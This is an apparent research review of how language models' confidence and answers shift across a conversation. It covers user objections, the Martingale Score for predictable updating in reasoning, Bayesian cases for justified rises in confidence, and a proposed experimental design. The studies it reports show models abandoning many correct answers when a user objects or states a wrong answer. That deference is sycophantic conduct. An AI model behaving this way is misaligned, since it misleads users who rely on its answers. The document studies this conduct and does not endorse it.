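A classifier kept fixed during a conversation may also stop measuring what it measured at first. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) reports that a model can represent a claim internally as factual at the start and as non-factual by the end, or the reverse. In Tran's data, the probability that the classifier scored a randomly chosen right answer above a wrong one fell from 0.85 to 0.65 after the user urged a wrong answer.

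### Disagreeing without supplying an answer

Users who object to a model's answer often both say that it is wrong and offer another answer. Tran separated these by varying the second message while keeping the first turn identical. Qwen2.5-7B initially answered 119 questions correctly and 81 incorrectly.

| User's second message | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers lost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Asks again | 0 | 5 |
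| Agrees | 2 | 8 |
| Objects, gives no answer | 12 | 71 |
| Gives the right answer | 57 | 10 |
| Objects and gives the right answer | 65 | 15 |
| Gives a wrong answer | 1 | 77 |
| Objects and gives a wrong answer | 0 | 30 |

(At least 80% of the right answers "lost" after an objection with the right answer are scoring errors.)

The corrections came mostly from the supplied answer. An objection that supplied no answer made the model abandon 60% of its right answers but correct only 15% of its wrong ones. Supplying the right answer without any objection corrected 70% of the wrong ones. In every full-size combination of model and question set that Tran kept, an objection with the right answer corrected at least four times as many errors as asking again or agreeing.

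In the last two rows, the model persisted more often when the user objected but did not claim to be more confident, so the result does not show entrenchment. The model lost 77 right answers when the user only stated a wrong one, and 30 when the user also objected. The explicit objection may have made it more resistant, although other parts of the wording changed too. Its stated confidence fell slightly more with the objection, by 0.17 instead of 0.14.

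Asking yet again fixed almost none of the 81 persistent errors, and starting a fresh chat or offering the option to abstain fixed none. Giving the model the right answer fixed between 75% and 95% of them, depending on the phrasing. The fresh chat is a weak test because the model always chose its most probable next token, so it would probably give much the same answer to the same question.

These errors can persist without hardening. The model may not know the right answer, and re-asking doesn't supply it. The model usually accepted the right answer when the user gave it, although it could have been copying. Copying probably isn't the whole explanation, because using a different name for the right answer still repaired 77% of the errors tested, and the model copied that name in only about half of the repairs. If high classifier scores meant hardened beliefs, they should have predicted which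 persistent errors would remain after the user gave the right answer, but they didn't in the three other models Tran checked.

Two preregistered replications covered 230 persistent errors from Qwen2.5-7B on more questions, 160 from Llama 3 8B, 139 from Mistral 7B and 61 from Qwen2.5-32B. Tran decided in advance that a message without an answer would count against the finding if it repaired at least 15% of a model's errors. None did under the planned scoring. Under a different scoring method, an "I don't know" message repaired 24 of Llama's 160 errors, exactly 15%, but that method had counted nine of those 24 answers as right from the start.

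Supplying the right answer repaired 89% to 94% of errors in the Qwen and Llama models. Mistral sometimes repeated the supplied answer only to reject it, and its true repair rate was between 25% and 55%. In a test of four models with real evidence, a retrieved sentence repaired 90 of 111 errors when it contained the answer and 20 of 330 when it didn't.

Tran did not preregister the comparison of the four measures. An earlier pilot had a preregistered prediction that stated confidence would rise when a user urged a wrong answer, but confidence fell.

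The finding that re-asking corrects almost no wrong answers may apply only to short answers, since Tran never prompted the model to reason, and longer replies greatly increased self-correction in *Room to Reconsider*. That study also shows that an answer format can make a model keep its answers. OLMo-2 7B never changed an answer when the researcher began its reply with "The answer is", but it abandoned 19.7% of its right answers when it could reply freely.

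### Calibration across turns

Several studies test whether confidence keeps matching accuracy as a conversation continues, and the result again depends on the measure. When the user in Tran's study urged a wrong answer, the average gap between confidence and accuracy shrank from 0.50 to 0.38 for stated confidence, grew from 0.23 to 0.41 for likelihood, and stayed near 0.2 for the true/false judgment. Even after the gap shrank, the model's stated confidence was not well calibrated, since it was still about 0.3 below accuracy on average.

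Zhang, Li and colleagues also tested Qwen2.5-7B on trivia and found that the gap for stated confidence *grew* after persuasion, from 0.44 to 0.58. The two studies used different persuasive messages and may have asked for confidence differently, so knowing both the model and the measure is not enough to predict whether the gap will grow or shrink.

The true/false judgment isn't always stable either. In Zhang and colleagues' city-guessing game, the filler turn raised Qwen2.5-72B's confidence on this measure but lowered the confidence the model stated after step-by-step reasoning by 4.8 points. It also lowered the model's probability that the clues were sufficient to identify the city by 11.8 points, which makes more sense, since the filler contained no clue.

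These measures also disagree within a single turn. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) found that stated confidence was 25 to 60 points higher than confidence based on token probabilities for the same items. Kumaran offers a possible reason. Models first answered questions and rated their confidence, then decided in a separate step whether to show each answer to a user or say "I don't know". After Kumaran controlled for token probabilities, stated confidence still predicted this decision but barely predicted whether the answer was right. Stated confidence therefore seems to partly reflect how likely a model is to commit to an answer.

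However, stated confidence can fall even when a model keeps its answer. After a re-ask, Tran's model kept most of its answers but stated less confidence in them. Kumaran compared different answers at one point in time, while Tran followed the same questions over time.

Tran found a consistent drop in stated confidence only in Qwen2.5-7B. Phi-4's stated confidence rose after all four messages in the first table, including the re-ask and the agreement. Harshavardhan (2026), in *Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models*, found differences between newer models even when the user never objected and just asked for more detail or an explanation. Over four of these follow-up turns, stated confidence fell by 3.2 points in Claude Sonnet 4.6 and rose by 0.1 in Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.7 in GPT-5.2. When Claude answered the same questions repeatedly in fresh chats, its confidence fell by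 only 0.4 points.

Each model answered just 15 questions in these conversations, and most of Claude's fall in confidence came from five open-ended ones. On factual questions, stated confidence was already close to 100% and did not change in any of the three models, so a ceiling effect could have hidden a rise. One of the possible follow-ups asked the model what it was "most and least confident about", which could have prompted some of the doubt.

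## Do models strengthen their first view while reasoning alone?

*Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) reports that language models show "belief entrenchment" as they reason, meaning that their beliefs tend to move in favour of the view they started with. The paper's tests measure **predictable updating**, a change of belief whose direction someone could forecast from the starting belief alone. Nobody corrects the model in the main tests, so the results can't show how models react to correction.

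### Why a forecastable change is a fault

Suppose you think a claim is 70% likely to be true. A test of the claim comes back positive 80% of the time if it is true and 40% of the time if it is false. By Bayes' rule, a positive result would raise your confidence to about 82.4%, and a negative one would lower it to about 43.8%. You have a 68% chance of seeing a positive result, so your confidence is more likely to rise than fall, but the rise would be smaller. Your average confidence after the test is therefore still 70% (0.68 × 82.4% + 0.32 × 43.8%).

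This is the **martingale property**. For anyone who follows Bayes' rule, the expected later belief equals the present one:

$$E[b_{\text{later}} \mid b_{\text{now}} = p] = p$$

If you expected to average 80% after the test, you would already have a reason to be at 80%.

He and colleagues test the property by fitting a line through many changes of belief:

$$b_{\text{later}} - b_{\text{start}} = \beta_0 + M\,b_{\text{start}} + \text{error}$$

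The slope *M*, called the **Martingale Score**, is the covariance between the change and the starting belief, divided by the variance of the starting beliefs. If the average change is zero at every starting belief, the covariance is zero and so is the score. A score of 0.10 means that a belief starting at 0.9 changes by 0.08 more than a belief starting at 0.1.

The score leaves out $\beta_0$, so a positive score does not always mean "entrenchment" in the sense of a view getting stronger. If $\beta_0$ is −0.10 and *M* is 0.10, a belief of 0.90 falls to 0.89 and a belief of 0.60 falls to 0.56. A model that raised every belief by 0.10 would score zero even though it broke the martingale property.

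### What the tests found

He et al. tested GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1, DeepSeek V3, Gemini 2.0 Flash and two Llama 4 models on questions about whether a future event would happen, questions from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their view, and questions about whether a conference should accept a paper, given its abstract and reviews. The models reasoned step by step with no special instruction, with an instruction to be critical of their own opinion, or with one to argue only for their existing belief. GPT-4o, acting as a judge, then read the reasoning and gave a probability after each step.

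The score was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, question type and instruction, and significantly so in 48. The reported averages are 0.037 for forecasting, 0.103 for opinions and 0.086 for paper reviews. The last figure appears to ignore minus signs, since the individual scores average 0.057 when the signs are kept. These are the signed averages for each instruction:

| Questions | Told to be critical | No instruction | Told to argue for existing belief |
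| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Forecasting | 0.018 | 0.031 | 0.062 |
| Opinions | 0.095 | 0.100 | 0.112 |
| Paper reviews | 0.087 | 0.086 | −0.002 |

Telling a model to be one-sided should raise a measure of entrenchment. The instruction doubled the score in forecasting, which is good evidence that the score detects a real effect there. But it barely changed the score for opinions, and for paper reviews it produced all three of the negative scores, including −0.149 for DeepSeek V3. A model told to argue one side may sound certain from its first sentence and have little room to become more certain in later steps, in which case the most stubborn reasoning would get a low score.

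He and colleagues describe the scores as applying to each reasoning step, so even small scores could add up. If 0.50 is the neutral point and the slope stays the same for five steps, a belief of 0.70 would grow to 0.74 with the average forecasting score and to 0.83 with the average opinion score.

He and colleagues also had two copies of each model debate the same questions from opposite sides. Only 15 of those 54 scores were significantly positive. On forecasting, 12 of 18 were negative. On paper reviews, all 18 were positive and averaged 0.14, well above the step-by-step figure, which sits badly with the paper's conclusion that debate reduces entrenchment. It is also unclear whose belief the score describes when two copies are defending opposite answers. (In Prasad and Nguyen's debates, each model at least bet on its own chances.)

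In forecasting, Martingale Scores further from zero in either direction were associated with worse predictions. He et al. measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, coded as 0 or 1. Always answering 50% gives a Brier score of 0.25. Step-by-step set-ups with a Martingale Score near zero did slightly better than that, and those near 0.04 did worse. He et al. did not establish the same link for paper reviews.

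He and colleagues call the link in forecasting causal, but they found it by comparing set-ups, with statistical adjustments for factors such as the model and the prompt. If a model's final forecasts are bold but barely predict the outcomes, it can get both a steep slope and a poor Brier score. That combination is a reason to distrust the model's final confidence, whether or not its first view caused the errors.

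### Could the judge produce the scores?

Random error in the judge's readings can't explain the positive scores, because it causes regression to the mean, which pushes the slope down. With *V* for the real variance of starting beliefs and σ² for the variance of the error, a perfectly rational reasoner would score:

$$M = \frac{-\sigma^2}{V + \sigma^2}$$

Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*, derive this bias and demonstrate it on a simulated rational agent. With noise added to its beliefs, the agent scored −0.035. They correct for the noise by using the belief from one step earlier:

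$$\tilde{M} = \frac{\text{Cov}(b_{t+1} - b_t,\; b_{t-1})}{\text{Cov}(b_t,\; b_{t-1})}$$

The error in the earlier reading is unrelated to the errors in the two later ones, so it no longer biases the slope downward. The agent's corrected score was +0.002. By the same reasoning, if noise made up 5% of the variance in He and colleagues' starting beliefs and was independent from step to step, the true forecasting average would be about 0.09 instead of 0.037.

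A consistent misreading is more of a problem, because it can make a fixed belief look as if it is strengthening. Suppose a model's belief is 0.90 on half the questions and 0.10 on the rest, and never changes. Its reasoning opens cautiously, so the judge reads the starting beliefs as 0.86 and 0.14, then reads the final ones correctly. The gap between the high and low beliefs appears to widen from 0.72 to 0.80, which gives a score of 0.08/0.72, or about 0.11. That is higher than all three reported averages.

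The misreading has to be larger to explain changes over several steps. The biggest comparison between judges had about 6.5 readings per question, so five or six changes. To produce the forecasting average at each of five changes, a judge would have to read a view of 0.90 as 0.83 at the start, or as 0.75 to produce the opinion average. Those are big errors, but a judge has little evidence of the model's view when the first paragraph only lists the relevant considerations.

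Hindsight could also raise the score, because the judge received all the steps at once. Suppose knowing how the reasoning ends moves the judge's estimate of each early belief a tenth of the way towards the later belief. The judge then overestimates beliefs that are about to rise and underestimates those about to fall. If the changes in belief have the same standard deviation as the starting beliefs, this bias alone gives a rational reasoner a score of 0.09. If the changes have half that standard deviation, the score is 0.02.

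Under its instructions, the judge reports its own belief as "an independent third-party observer" rather than estimating the model's belief. If a one-sided argument persuades the judge, the reported confidence will therefore rise even if the model was certain throughout. The judge must also report its belief before the first step, when the model has written nothing.

He and colleagues compared GPT-4o's readings with those of three other models and two people, found correlations of 0.72 to 0.88, and concluded that judge bias is "highly unlikely" to explain the results. The correlations show that the readings aren't arbitrary, but they can't rule out the misreading in the example above. If a judge read 0.86 and 0.14 at the start, its scores would still correlate at over 0.99 with those of a judge who read every step correctly. The people and the other models also followed the same instructions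 as GPT-4o, so they could share its hindsight, and neither person scored more than 20 questions.

Even if a model's beliefs were measured perfectly, a positive score wouldn't always indicate a fault. The martingale property describes how a reasoner should expect its own beliefs to change, and average changes over real questions match that expectation only if the starting beliefs are well calibrated. If a model starts at 60% confidence on claims that are true 80% of the time, good reasoning should usually raise its confidence, and the slope will be positive. However, the set-ups with larger scores made worse forecasts, which is evidence against this explanation.

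The scores are fairly good evidence that a model's written reasoning becomes more one-sided in a direction predictable from its opening. This matters to users because they have only the text to evaluate. The scores are weaker evidence that the model becomes more confident, since no one measured its confidence separately from the judge's reading.

(*Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* is a related paper from 2025. It separates two places where a first view could enter, the reasoning a model writes and the answer it draws from that reasoning. The Martingale Score doesn't distinguish them.)

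### What happens when evidence arrives

Akke and colleagues applied their corrected score to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Kimi K2.5, Qwen3.5 and GLM-4.7, and got the opposite result. In tasks such as finding the best combination of ingredients for a chemical reaction, the models chose experiments in batches and received the results of each batch before choosing the next. The researchers used GPT-5-mini to estimate, from the reasoning at each step, the probability the model gave to each ingredient being in the best combination.

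The scores were negative at every step, meaning the models overreacted to the new data. Their beliefs moved about three times as far after the first batch as after later ones. The scores were still negative when the researchers disguised the ingredients as unrelated things like cars and trees, so that knowledge of chemistry couldn't help. Results were similar when the researchers inferred beliefs from the experiments the models chose, without using their written reasoning.

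Akke and colleagues suggest that models entrench when they reason alone and overreact when they receive data. Both studies fit that explanation, but they also used different models, tasks and judging procedures. GPT-5-mini, for instance, read one step at a time, so it couldn't use hindsight. *Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning* (2026) also finds overreaction in Qwen3-32B's forecasts of a series of numbers.

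Models don't always overreact to new evidence, though. *DERELAB* (2026) tested how models revise conclusions drawn from general rules when they learn of exceptions and other conflicting information. It found significant confirmation bias in 17 of 19 combinations of model and reasoning type. When Qwen3-32B used extended thinking, the bias nearly vanished on one reasoning type. But DeepSeek R1, also trained to reason at length, scored significantly lower than the other models in He and colleagues' tests, so longer reasoning doesn't necessarily make updating more predictable.

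### Training models to update less predictably

He and colleagues propose using the Martingale Score as a training target. They argue that if training lowered both this score and the Brier score, that would be further evidence that the Martingale Score measures reasoning quality.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, trained models on the martingale property without using the score. They asked Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo-3 7B the same multiple-choice question many times in a row and read each option's probability directly, so they needed no judge. In a test on Llama, the probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled, though nobody had challenged the model or told it anything new. Their method measures only the size of the drift, so it doesn't show that the first answer became more probable.

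They then trained the models to make their early probabilities match the later ones. This greatly reduced the drift but didn't reliably improve calibration, since a model can be consistently overconfident. On school science questions, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.13 when they asked the original Llama model directly. After training, it was 0.19 with one sample answer in the prompt and 0.08 with five.

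*Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not*, a post from an Anthropic fellowship project, uses the Martingale Score to measure confirmation bias, one of seven failings it examines. Training a model on one measure rarely improved another, and about half the time the training was useless or harmful. The post also found no correlation across system prompts between models' accuracy at forecasting and their accuracy at reviewing papers.

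## When is it reasonable to grow more confident after a challenge?

Someone who follows Bayes' rule can't expect the next piece of evidence to raise their confidence on average, but a particular challenge may still raise it. Most challenges should lower confidence, because people object more often to wrong answers than to right ones. If a challenge is more likely when the answer is right than when it is wrong, confidence should rise. That rise still counts as entrenchment, because the definition includes justified rises.

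### A source that is usually wrong

Suppose a model has 70% confidence in its answer to a two-option question, and a source that is right 40% of the time picks the other option. The source opposes 60% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones, so its disagreement multiplies the odds that the model is right by 60/40, or 1.5. Those odds rise from 7:3 to 10.5:3, so the model's confidence should rise to 78%.

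| Source's accuracy | Confidence if it opposes | Confidence if it agrees |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 40% | 78% | 61% |
| 50% | 70% | 70% |
| 60% | 61% | 78% |
| 80% | 37% | 90% |

With four options, 40% accuracy is better than guessing. If the source's mistakes and the model's remaining doubt are spread evenly over the other options, disagreement from the same source should lower the model's confidence to about 64%.

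People seem to treat some sources as evidence for the opposite of what they say. In *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018) asked 99 people to rate from 0 to 10 how convincing they found various claims, such as that valium is one of the best remedies for a severe cough. They then asked again after attributing each claim to someone, such as a clinical nurse specialist or a drug addict. Ratings rose by 1.84 points with reliable sources and fell by 0.72 with unreliable ones. In a replication with 79 people, they rose by 2.23 and fell by 1.73. Some of the fall may reflect the wording, since people can find a claim less convincing from a drug addict without thinking it less likely to be true. Distrust of this kind could also explain why Prike and colleagues found some backfire when readers doubted the correction.

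In the latitude experiments, by contrast, every adviser was described as right at least half the time, so the ideal observer never had a reason to become more confident after opposition. Guo and colleagues described some sources as worse than chance, but the two small models they tested still moved towards those sources' advice.

People can invent the distrust after hearing the message, which weakens this justification. Collins and colleagues also had 131 people rate how reliable sources were before and after learning what the sources had claimed. Unexpected claims lowered the ratings by 1.12 points out of 10, but the replication of this result was inconclusive.

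Trusting a source less after it makes an implausible claim is reasonable, but using that lower trust as a new reason to reject the claim is a mistake. Suppose a source is equally likely to be 80% or 40% accurate, and it disagrees with an answer you hold with 70% confidence. Under Bayes' rule, the probability that the source is 40% accurate rises from 50% to 59%, and your confidence in the answer falls to 61%. If you instead decide that the source must be 40% accurate because it disagreed, and then update on that same disagreement, your confidence rises to 78%.

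On a two-option question, a source's disagreement alone can't justify greater confidence if its expected accuracy was above 50% before it spoke and it is equally accurate whichever answer is right. Any reason to distrust the source has to come from elsewhere, such as its record on other questions.

### A critic with only a weak objection

A weak objection can be evidence for a claim if the critic would have used a strong one had it existed. Suppose a critic always objects, and the objection is weak 80% of the time when the claim is true but only 40% of the time when it is false. A weak objection then doubles the odds that the claim is true, raising confidence from 70% to 82%. A strong objection is three times as likely when the claim is false, so it lowers confidence to 44%. The average of these two results, weighted by how often each kind of objection occurs, is still 70%.

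Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins (2022) tested this reasoning with a game in *A Pragmatic Account of the Weak Evidence Effect*. Participants had to judge whether five hidden sticks, each between 1 and 9 inches long, averaged more than 5 inches. A contestant who could see all the sticks revealed one, and would earn a reward if the participant judged them long (or, in another version, short). A 6-inch stick is longer than the midpoint, but if a contestant who wants a "long" judgment always shows the longest stick, the other four can't be longer than 6 inches, so the average is probably below 5.

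Before playing, the 723 participants said which stick they expected a contestant to show. Among the 485 who expected the strongest evidence, belief in the contestant's side after weak evidence averaged 34.7 on a scale where 50 is neutral. Among the other 238, it averaged 50.1. Barnett and colleagues measured these expectations rather than assigning them, so the two groups may also have differed in attention or motivation.

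A non-social explanation is that people compare an argument with a minimum standard and, if it falls short, count it as evidence against the side it supports. In *When negative evidence increases confidence* (2002), a weak case for one side of a dispute often raised confidence in the other, especially when the other side had already made a strong case. Barnett and colleagues' model fitted their own data only slightly better than minimum-standard models did.

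*Damned by Faint Praise* (Harris, Corner and Hahn, 2009) reports a similar effect in references for James, a university maths applicant. Students rated him less suitable after his maths teacher praised him only for being punctual and trying to look smart. The same praise had no reliable effect when it came from a tutor who saw him once a term, and it raised the ratings when the teacher had first praised his mathematics. The effect requires that a referee be more likely not to mention James's ability if he is bad at maths than if he is good. Of the 62 students who read only the weak praise, four gave probabilities that did not meet this condition, and none of them showed the effect.

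A chatbot user who only writes "I don't think that's right" usually hasn't searched for the best possible objection, so a weak one is little evidence that the model's answer is correct. A debate opponent has more reason to search, so a weak speech could justify a higher bet on winning a single debate. It couldn't justify the average rise in bets that Prasad and Nguyen found, because both sides can't usually have the weaker opponent.

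### A second look at the answer

A challenge can also raise confidence indirectly, by prompting a check. Suppose a model is 70% confident in its answer, and a second calculation gives the same result 90% of the time when the first answer was right and 50% of the time when it was wrong. Getting the same result multiplies the odds by 1.8 and raises confidence to 81%. A different result lowers it to 32%. If the model repeats its earlier working, it will reach the same answer equally often whether it was right or wrong, and confidence should stay at 70%.

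The rise to 81% is justified only if the objection was uninformative. If users object twice as often to wrong answers, the objection first lowers confidence to 54%, and a successful check brings it back only to 68%. Confidence would then rise overall only if the check confirmed right answers more than twice as often as wrong ones. Longer replies helped small models correct their errors in *Room to Reconsider*, so a model's new working can be informative. But a neutral request to check the answer might produce the same evidence, and subtracting the change in confidence after such a request would then remove the rise.

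Whether it is reasonable to grow more confident depends more on what someone finds when checking the challenge than on why they checked it. In *Disagreement, Dogmatism, and Belief Polarization*, the philosopher Kelly imagines Cebes, who doubts that humans have immortal souls, listening to Socrates argue that they do. In one version, Cebes reasons that the conclusion is false, so the argument must contain a mistake. In the other, his disbelief makes him examine the argument more closely, and he finds a real equivocation. His prior view affects the outcome in both versions, but only the equivocation gives him a reason that would also count for somebody who agreed with Socrates.

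Kelly objects that the first kind of reasoning makes the conclusion depend on the order of the evidence. If two equally reliable authorities disagree, a person who dismisses anything contrary to their current view will side with whichever they consulted first.

Even in the second version, Cebes only *remains* unconvinced. Finding a flaw in an objection removes a reason to lower confidence, which usually returns confidence to its earlier level but doesn't raise it further. To become more confident than before, Cebes would need another reason, such as the belief that Socrates would have used a better argument if he had one.

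Language models can write a fluent defence of almost any answer, so a model's own convincing rebuttal is weak evidence that its answer is right. Suppose a model told to defend its answer produces a convincing rebuttal for 95% of its right answers and 90% of its wrong ones. If it was 70% confident before the challenge, producing a convincing rebuttal should raise its confidence to only about 71%. If its confidence rises much more than that, it is treating the rebuttal as independent evidence, although it would probably have written something equally convincing had it been wrong.

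### When the same evidence pushes people apart

Psychologists have often treated **belief polarization**, in which people with opposing views both become more confident after seeing the same evidence, as a clear sign of irrationality. *Belief polarization is not always irrational* (Jern, Chang and Kemp, 2014) shows that it can be rational. If two people agree on how likely the evidence is under each hypothesis, Bayes' rule must move their beliefs in the same direction. But their beliefs can move apart if the meaning of the evidence depends on another fact they disagree about. In one example, two people see an unfinished chess game in which white is winning, and they draw opposite conclusions about who the better player is because they disagree about who is playing white.

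Jern and colleagues apply this to the 1979 death penalty experiment. They imagine Alice, who is 80% confident that the death penalty deters crime but thinks that most experts probably disagree. They assume that studies are usually correct when the experts are right, and no more accurate than chance when the experts are wrong. Two conflicting studies therefore suggest that the experts are wrong, which to Alice means that the death penalty deters crime. With the paper's illustrative probabilities, her confidence rises to about 88%. Bob, who starts with the opposite views, moves just as far the other way.

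Jern and colleagues also tested how 417 people handled conflicting evidence about a fictional patient. The patient had one of four diseases, which were divided into two classes, and participants judged which class was more likely. In one condition, one test pointed to the most common disease and the other to a rare disease from the opposite class. It made sense to dismiss the second test as a mistake and become more confident in the likelier class. When the researchers pointed out that the tests couldn't both be right, 43% of people became more confident, compared with 22% in a control condition where the results gave no reason to. Without that reminder, the most common response was to become less confident. The researchers call this "qualified support" for their account.

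These examples are only partly relevant to corrections because they combine supporting and contrary evidence. In a similar example from the paper, a doctor starts out 65% confident that a patient has one class of disease and should end at 82% after both tests. The contrary test alone would lower that confidence to 50%, so the rise depends on the supporting test.

The paper's closest match to a pure challenge is a 1975 experiment by Batson, in which committed Christians became more certain of their faith after reading a story about church leaders covering up evidence against it. Jern and colleagues suggest that some believers may expect attacks on their faith if it is true, so an attack would confirm what they expected. *What people learn from punishment* applies similar reasoning to authorities. In its simulations, people who started with different views of an authority stayed divided, or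 grew further apart, after seeing it impose the same punishments.

It is unclear how often this happens outside such models. Guess and Coppock found no polarization when they adapted the death penalty experiment, and *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes* concluded that genuine polarization after mixed evidence occurs, but infrequently. Jern and colleagues offer their accounts as possibilities that the original experiments can't rule out, and don't claim that participants reasoned this way.

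### Telling a justified rise from an unjustified one

The right background beliefs could justify almost any single rise in confidence, but none can justify changing a belief in the same direction whatever the evidence is. Jern and colleagues give the example of a gambler who becomes surer that a roulette wheel favours red after every spin, whether it lands on red, black or green.

Dorst (2023) explains in *Rational Polarization* that if learning something would raise a standard Bayesian's confidence, learning its opposite must lower it. So if opposition from a bad source makes a model more confident, agreement from that source should make it less confident. If the model's confidence rises in both cases, distrust of the source can't justify the increase.

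Dorst thinks the standard rule is too strict when evidence is ambiguous. Suppose you search for a word that completes a string of letters with gaps, and you start out 50% confident that there is one. If you find a word, you can be certain. If you don't, you may have missed it, and Dorst argues that it can be rational to stay near 50%. Your average confidence then rises predictably over many searches. For example, if half the strings have a solution and you find half of those, dropping only to 45% after each failure raises your average confidence from 50% to 59%. Your average squared error still falls from 0.25 to 0.18, though a standard Bayesian would drop to 33% and reach 0.17. Dorst argues that confirmation bias can be rational in the same way, when existing beliefs make it easier to spot flaws in opposing arguments. A predictable rise in a model's confidence might therefore be defensible,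 but only if its confidence also becomes more accurate.

Whether a rise is justified also depends on what it tracks:

- **Source accuracy.** On a two-option question, a rise after opposition from a 40%-accurate source should disappear at 50% and become a fall at 60%. A model that becomes equally confident after opposition from all three isn't responding to their accuracy.
- **Argument quality.** A weak objection from a motivated critic may raise confidence, but a strong one should lower it. If a sound proof that the answer is wrong raises confidence as much as a bare "no" does, the model isn't weighing the argument.
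- **Truth of the original answer.** A useful check should separate right answers from wrong ones. With the check described above, answers that start at 70% confidence should end at an average of 76% if they are right and 56% if they are wrong. If confidence rises by the same amount in both groups, the new working has added no information about which answers to trust.

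## What experiment would separate entrenchment from an artifact?

*Countering antivaccination attitudes* (Horne, Powell and colleagues, 2015) describes a study of people that is a good model for such an experiment. The researchers asked participants five questions about vaccines. The next day, they randomly assigned each person to read warnings about the diseases that vaccines prevent, evidence that vaccines don't cause autism, or an unrelated text about science, and then asked the same questions again. The final sample was 315 people.

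The third of participants who began with the most favourable views of vaccines became slightly less favourable in all three groups, including the one that read the unrelated text. Horne and colleagues attributed this apparent backfire to ceiling effects and regression to the mean. In their 2020 review, Swire-Thompson and colleagues knew of no other backfire study that combined random assignment, a control group, and measurements before and after.

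Among these favourable participants, attitudes fell further after the disease warnings than after the control group's unrelated text, but the difference wasn't significant (*p* = 0.077). The comparison covered only 68 people, too few to establish a small backfire or rule one out.

With a language model, a researcher can copy a conversation after the first answer and continue each copy differently. The copies are identical up to the message that differs, so each claim serves as its own control. In experiments on people, random assignment makes groups similar only on average, and some participants drop out. Of the 720 people Horne and colleagues invited back, 341 returned. Tran used copies of conversations to vary the user's second message, and Kumaran and colleagues used them to show or hide the first answer. A small team could do both in one experiment.

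### Twelve ways to continue

Suppose the question is when the Montreal metro opened, the options are 1962, 1964, 1966 and 1968, and the model wrongly picks 1964. The user then sends one of six messages:

| Branch | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Re-ask | "Here is the question again: was it 1962, 1964, 1966 or 1968?" |
| Agreement | "I think it was 1964." |
| Bare disagreement | "I don't think it was 1964." |
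| Disagreement with a wrong answer | "I don't think it was 1964. It was 1962." |
| Disagreement with good evidence | "I don't think it was 1964. It opened in October 1966, six months before Expo 67." |
| Unrelated text | "Onions keep best somewhere dry and dark. Don't store them next to potatoes." |

Each message goes into two copies of the conversation, one with the model's first answer and one with "xx" in its place, which makes twelve branches. The messages name the year because "that's wrong" would make no sense as a reply to "xx".

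The questions need more than two options, so that a user who rejects a wrong answer can suggest a different wrong one. The good-evidence branch works only for questions the model first got wrong, since there is no good evidence against a right answer. The unrelated text should be as long as the evidence. The re-ask shouldn't tell the model to reconsider or to keep its answer, because either instruction can change the baseline.

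### Measuring confidence

In every branch, the experimenter asks the model how likely it is that the metro opened in 1964, even if the model would now say 1966. The experiment therefore measures confidence in the original claim in every case, including those where the model has abandoned it.

The team should use at least two measures, for example a stated number from 0 to 100 and a forced true/false judgment based on token probabilities. If token probabilities aren't available, the team can count how often the model picks 1964 over many runs. Kumaran found that stated confidence tracks commitment to an answer more than correctness, so a rise in stated confidence alone would be ambiguous.

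The starting confidence score comes from a separate copy of the conversation, so the model never sees it. The model gives the later score right after the user's message, before replying, so writing a reply can't affect the score as it could in the debate experiments. In a further set of copies, the model would reply before rating its confidence, to test whether writing a defence raises confidence.

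Ghosh and colleagues point out that most benchmarks of stated confidence use a single wording. A reasonable minimum here would be four wordings with three runs each, two asking whether the claim is true and two asking whether it is false. Tran found that corrections come mostly from the supplied answer, and this result held across 27 everyday paraphrases of the user's messages.

In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) advises against setting the temperature to 0 to avoid repeated runs. At temperature 0, a model that would otherwise answer "true" 51% of the time always answers "true", which exaggerates the differences between questions. In one of Miller's examples, this triples the smallest variance that a researcher can reach by repeating runs.

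The claims should start near the middle of the scale, for example between 30 and 70 on both measures. The team should use one set of runs to select the claims and another to measure their starting scores, because some claims will land in the middle by luck. The stated measure isn't suitable for models that almost never state a confidence below 90.

Two practical problems can spoil the data without anyone noticing:

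- **Broken replies.** In Tran's study, Llama 3 8B kept writing after its answer had ended. Cutting off the excess changed whether 9% to 19% of its second answers counted as right. Someone has to read a sample of the replies.
- **Changes to the service.** Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, had to collect one model's answers in two separate periods, which contained different mixes of questions. Any difference between the periods could therefore come from the questions or from the service. Running all the branches of a claim close together, in random order, avoids this.

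### The planned comparison

For each claim, the team averages the scores within each branch and calculates:

$$D = C_{\text{bare disagreement}} - C_{\text{re-ask}}$$

The main result is the average of *D* over all claims, computed from the branches that show the first answer, as a real chat does. The starting score cancels out of *D*, but the team still needs it to check whether confidence rose.

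Before collecting any data, the team should publish the claims, the messages, this comparison, and a rule for missing scores. Jhang did this in October 2026 for 45 tests of bias in models that included GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. The rule was to repeat the analysis with the worst possible value for each missing score. In one test of Gemini 3.8 Flash, the effect was either 1.64 points (*p* = 0.011) or 1.14 points (*p* = 0.17), depending on how one incomplete item was handled.

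Tests of the other branches and any subgroups are secondary, and the team should correct them for multiple comparisons. *evalci* (2026) describes a free Python library that makes this correction, although its power calculations are for accuracy scores, not confidence.

### How many claims?

Miller gives a formula for the number of questions needed to detect a difference between paired scores. Suppose the team wants an 80% chance of detecting an average difference of 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, and *D* has a standard deviation of 0.20 between claims:

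$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times 0.20^2}{0.02^2} = 784$$

The 1.96 sets the false-positive rate at 5%, and the 0.84 sets the power at 80%. The standard deviation is a guess until the team runs a pilot. The team would need 196 claims if it turned out to be 0.10 and 1,764 if it turned out to be 0.30.

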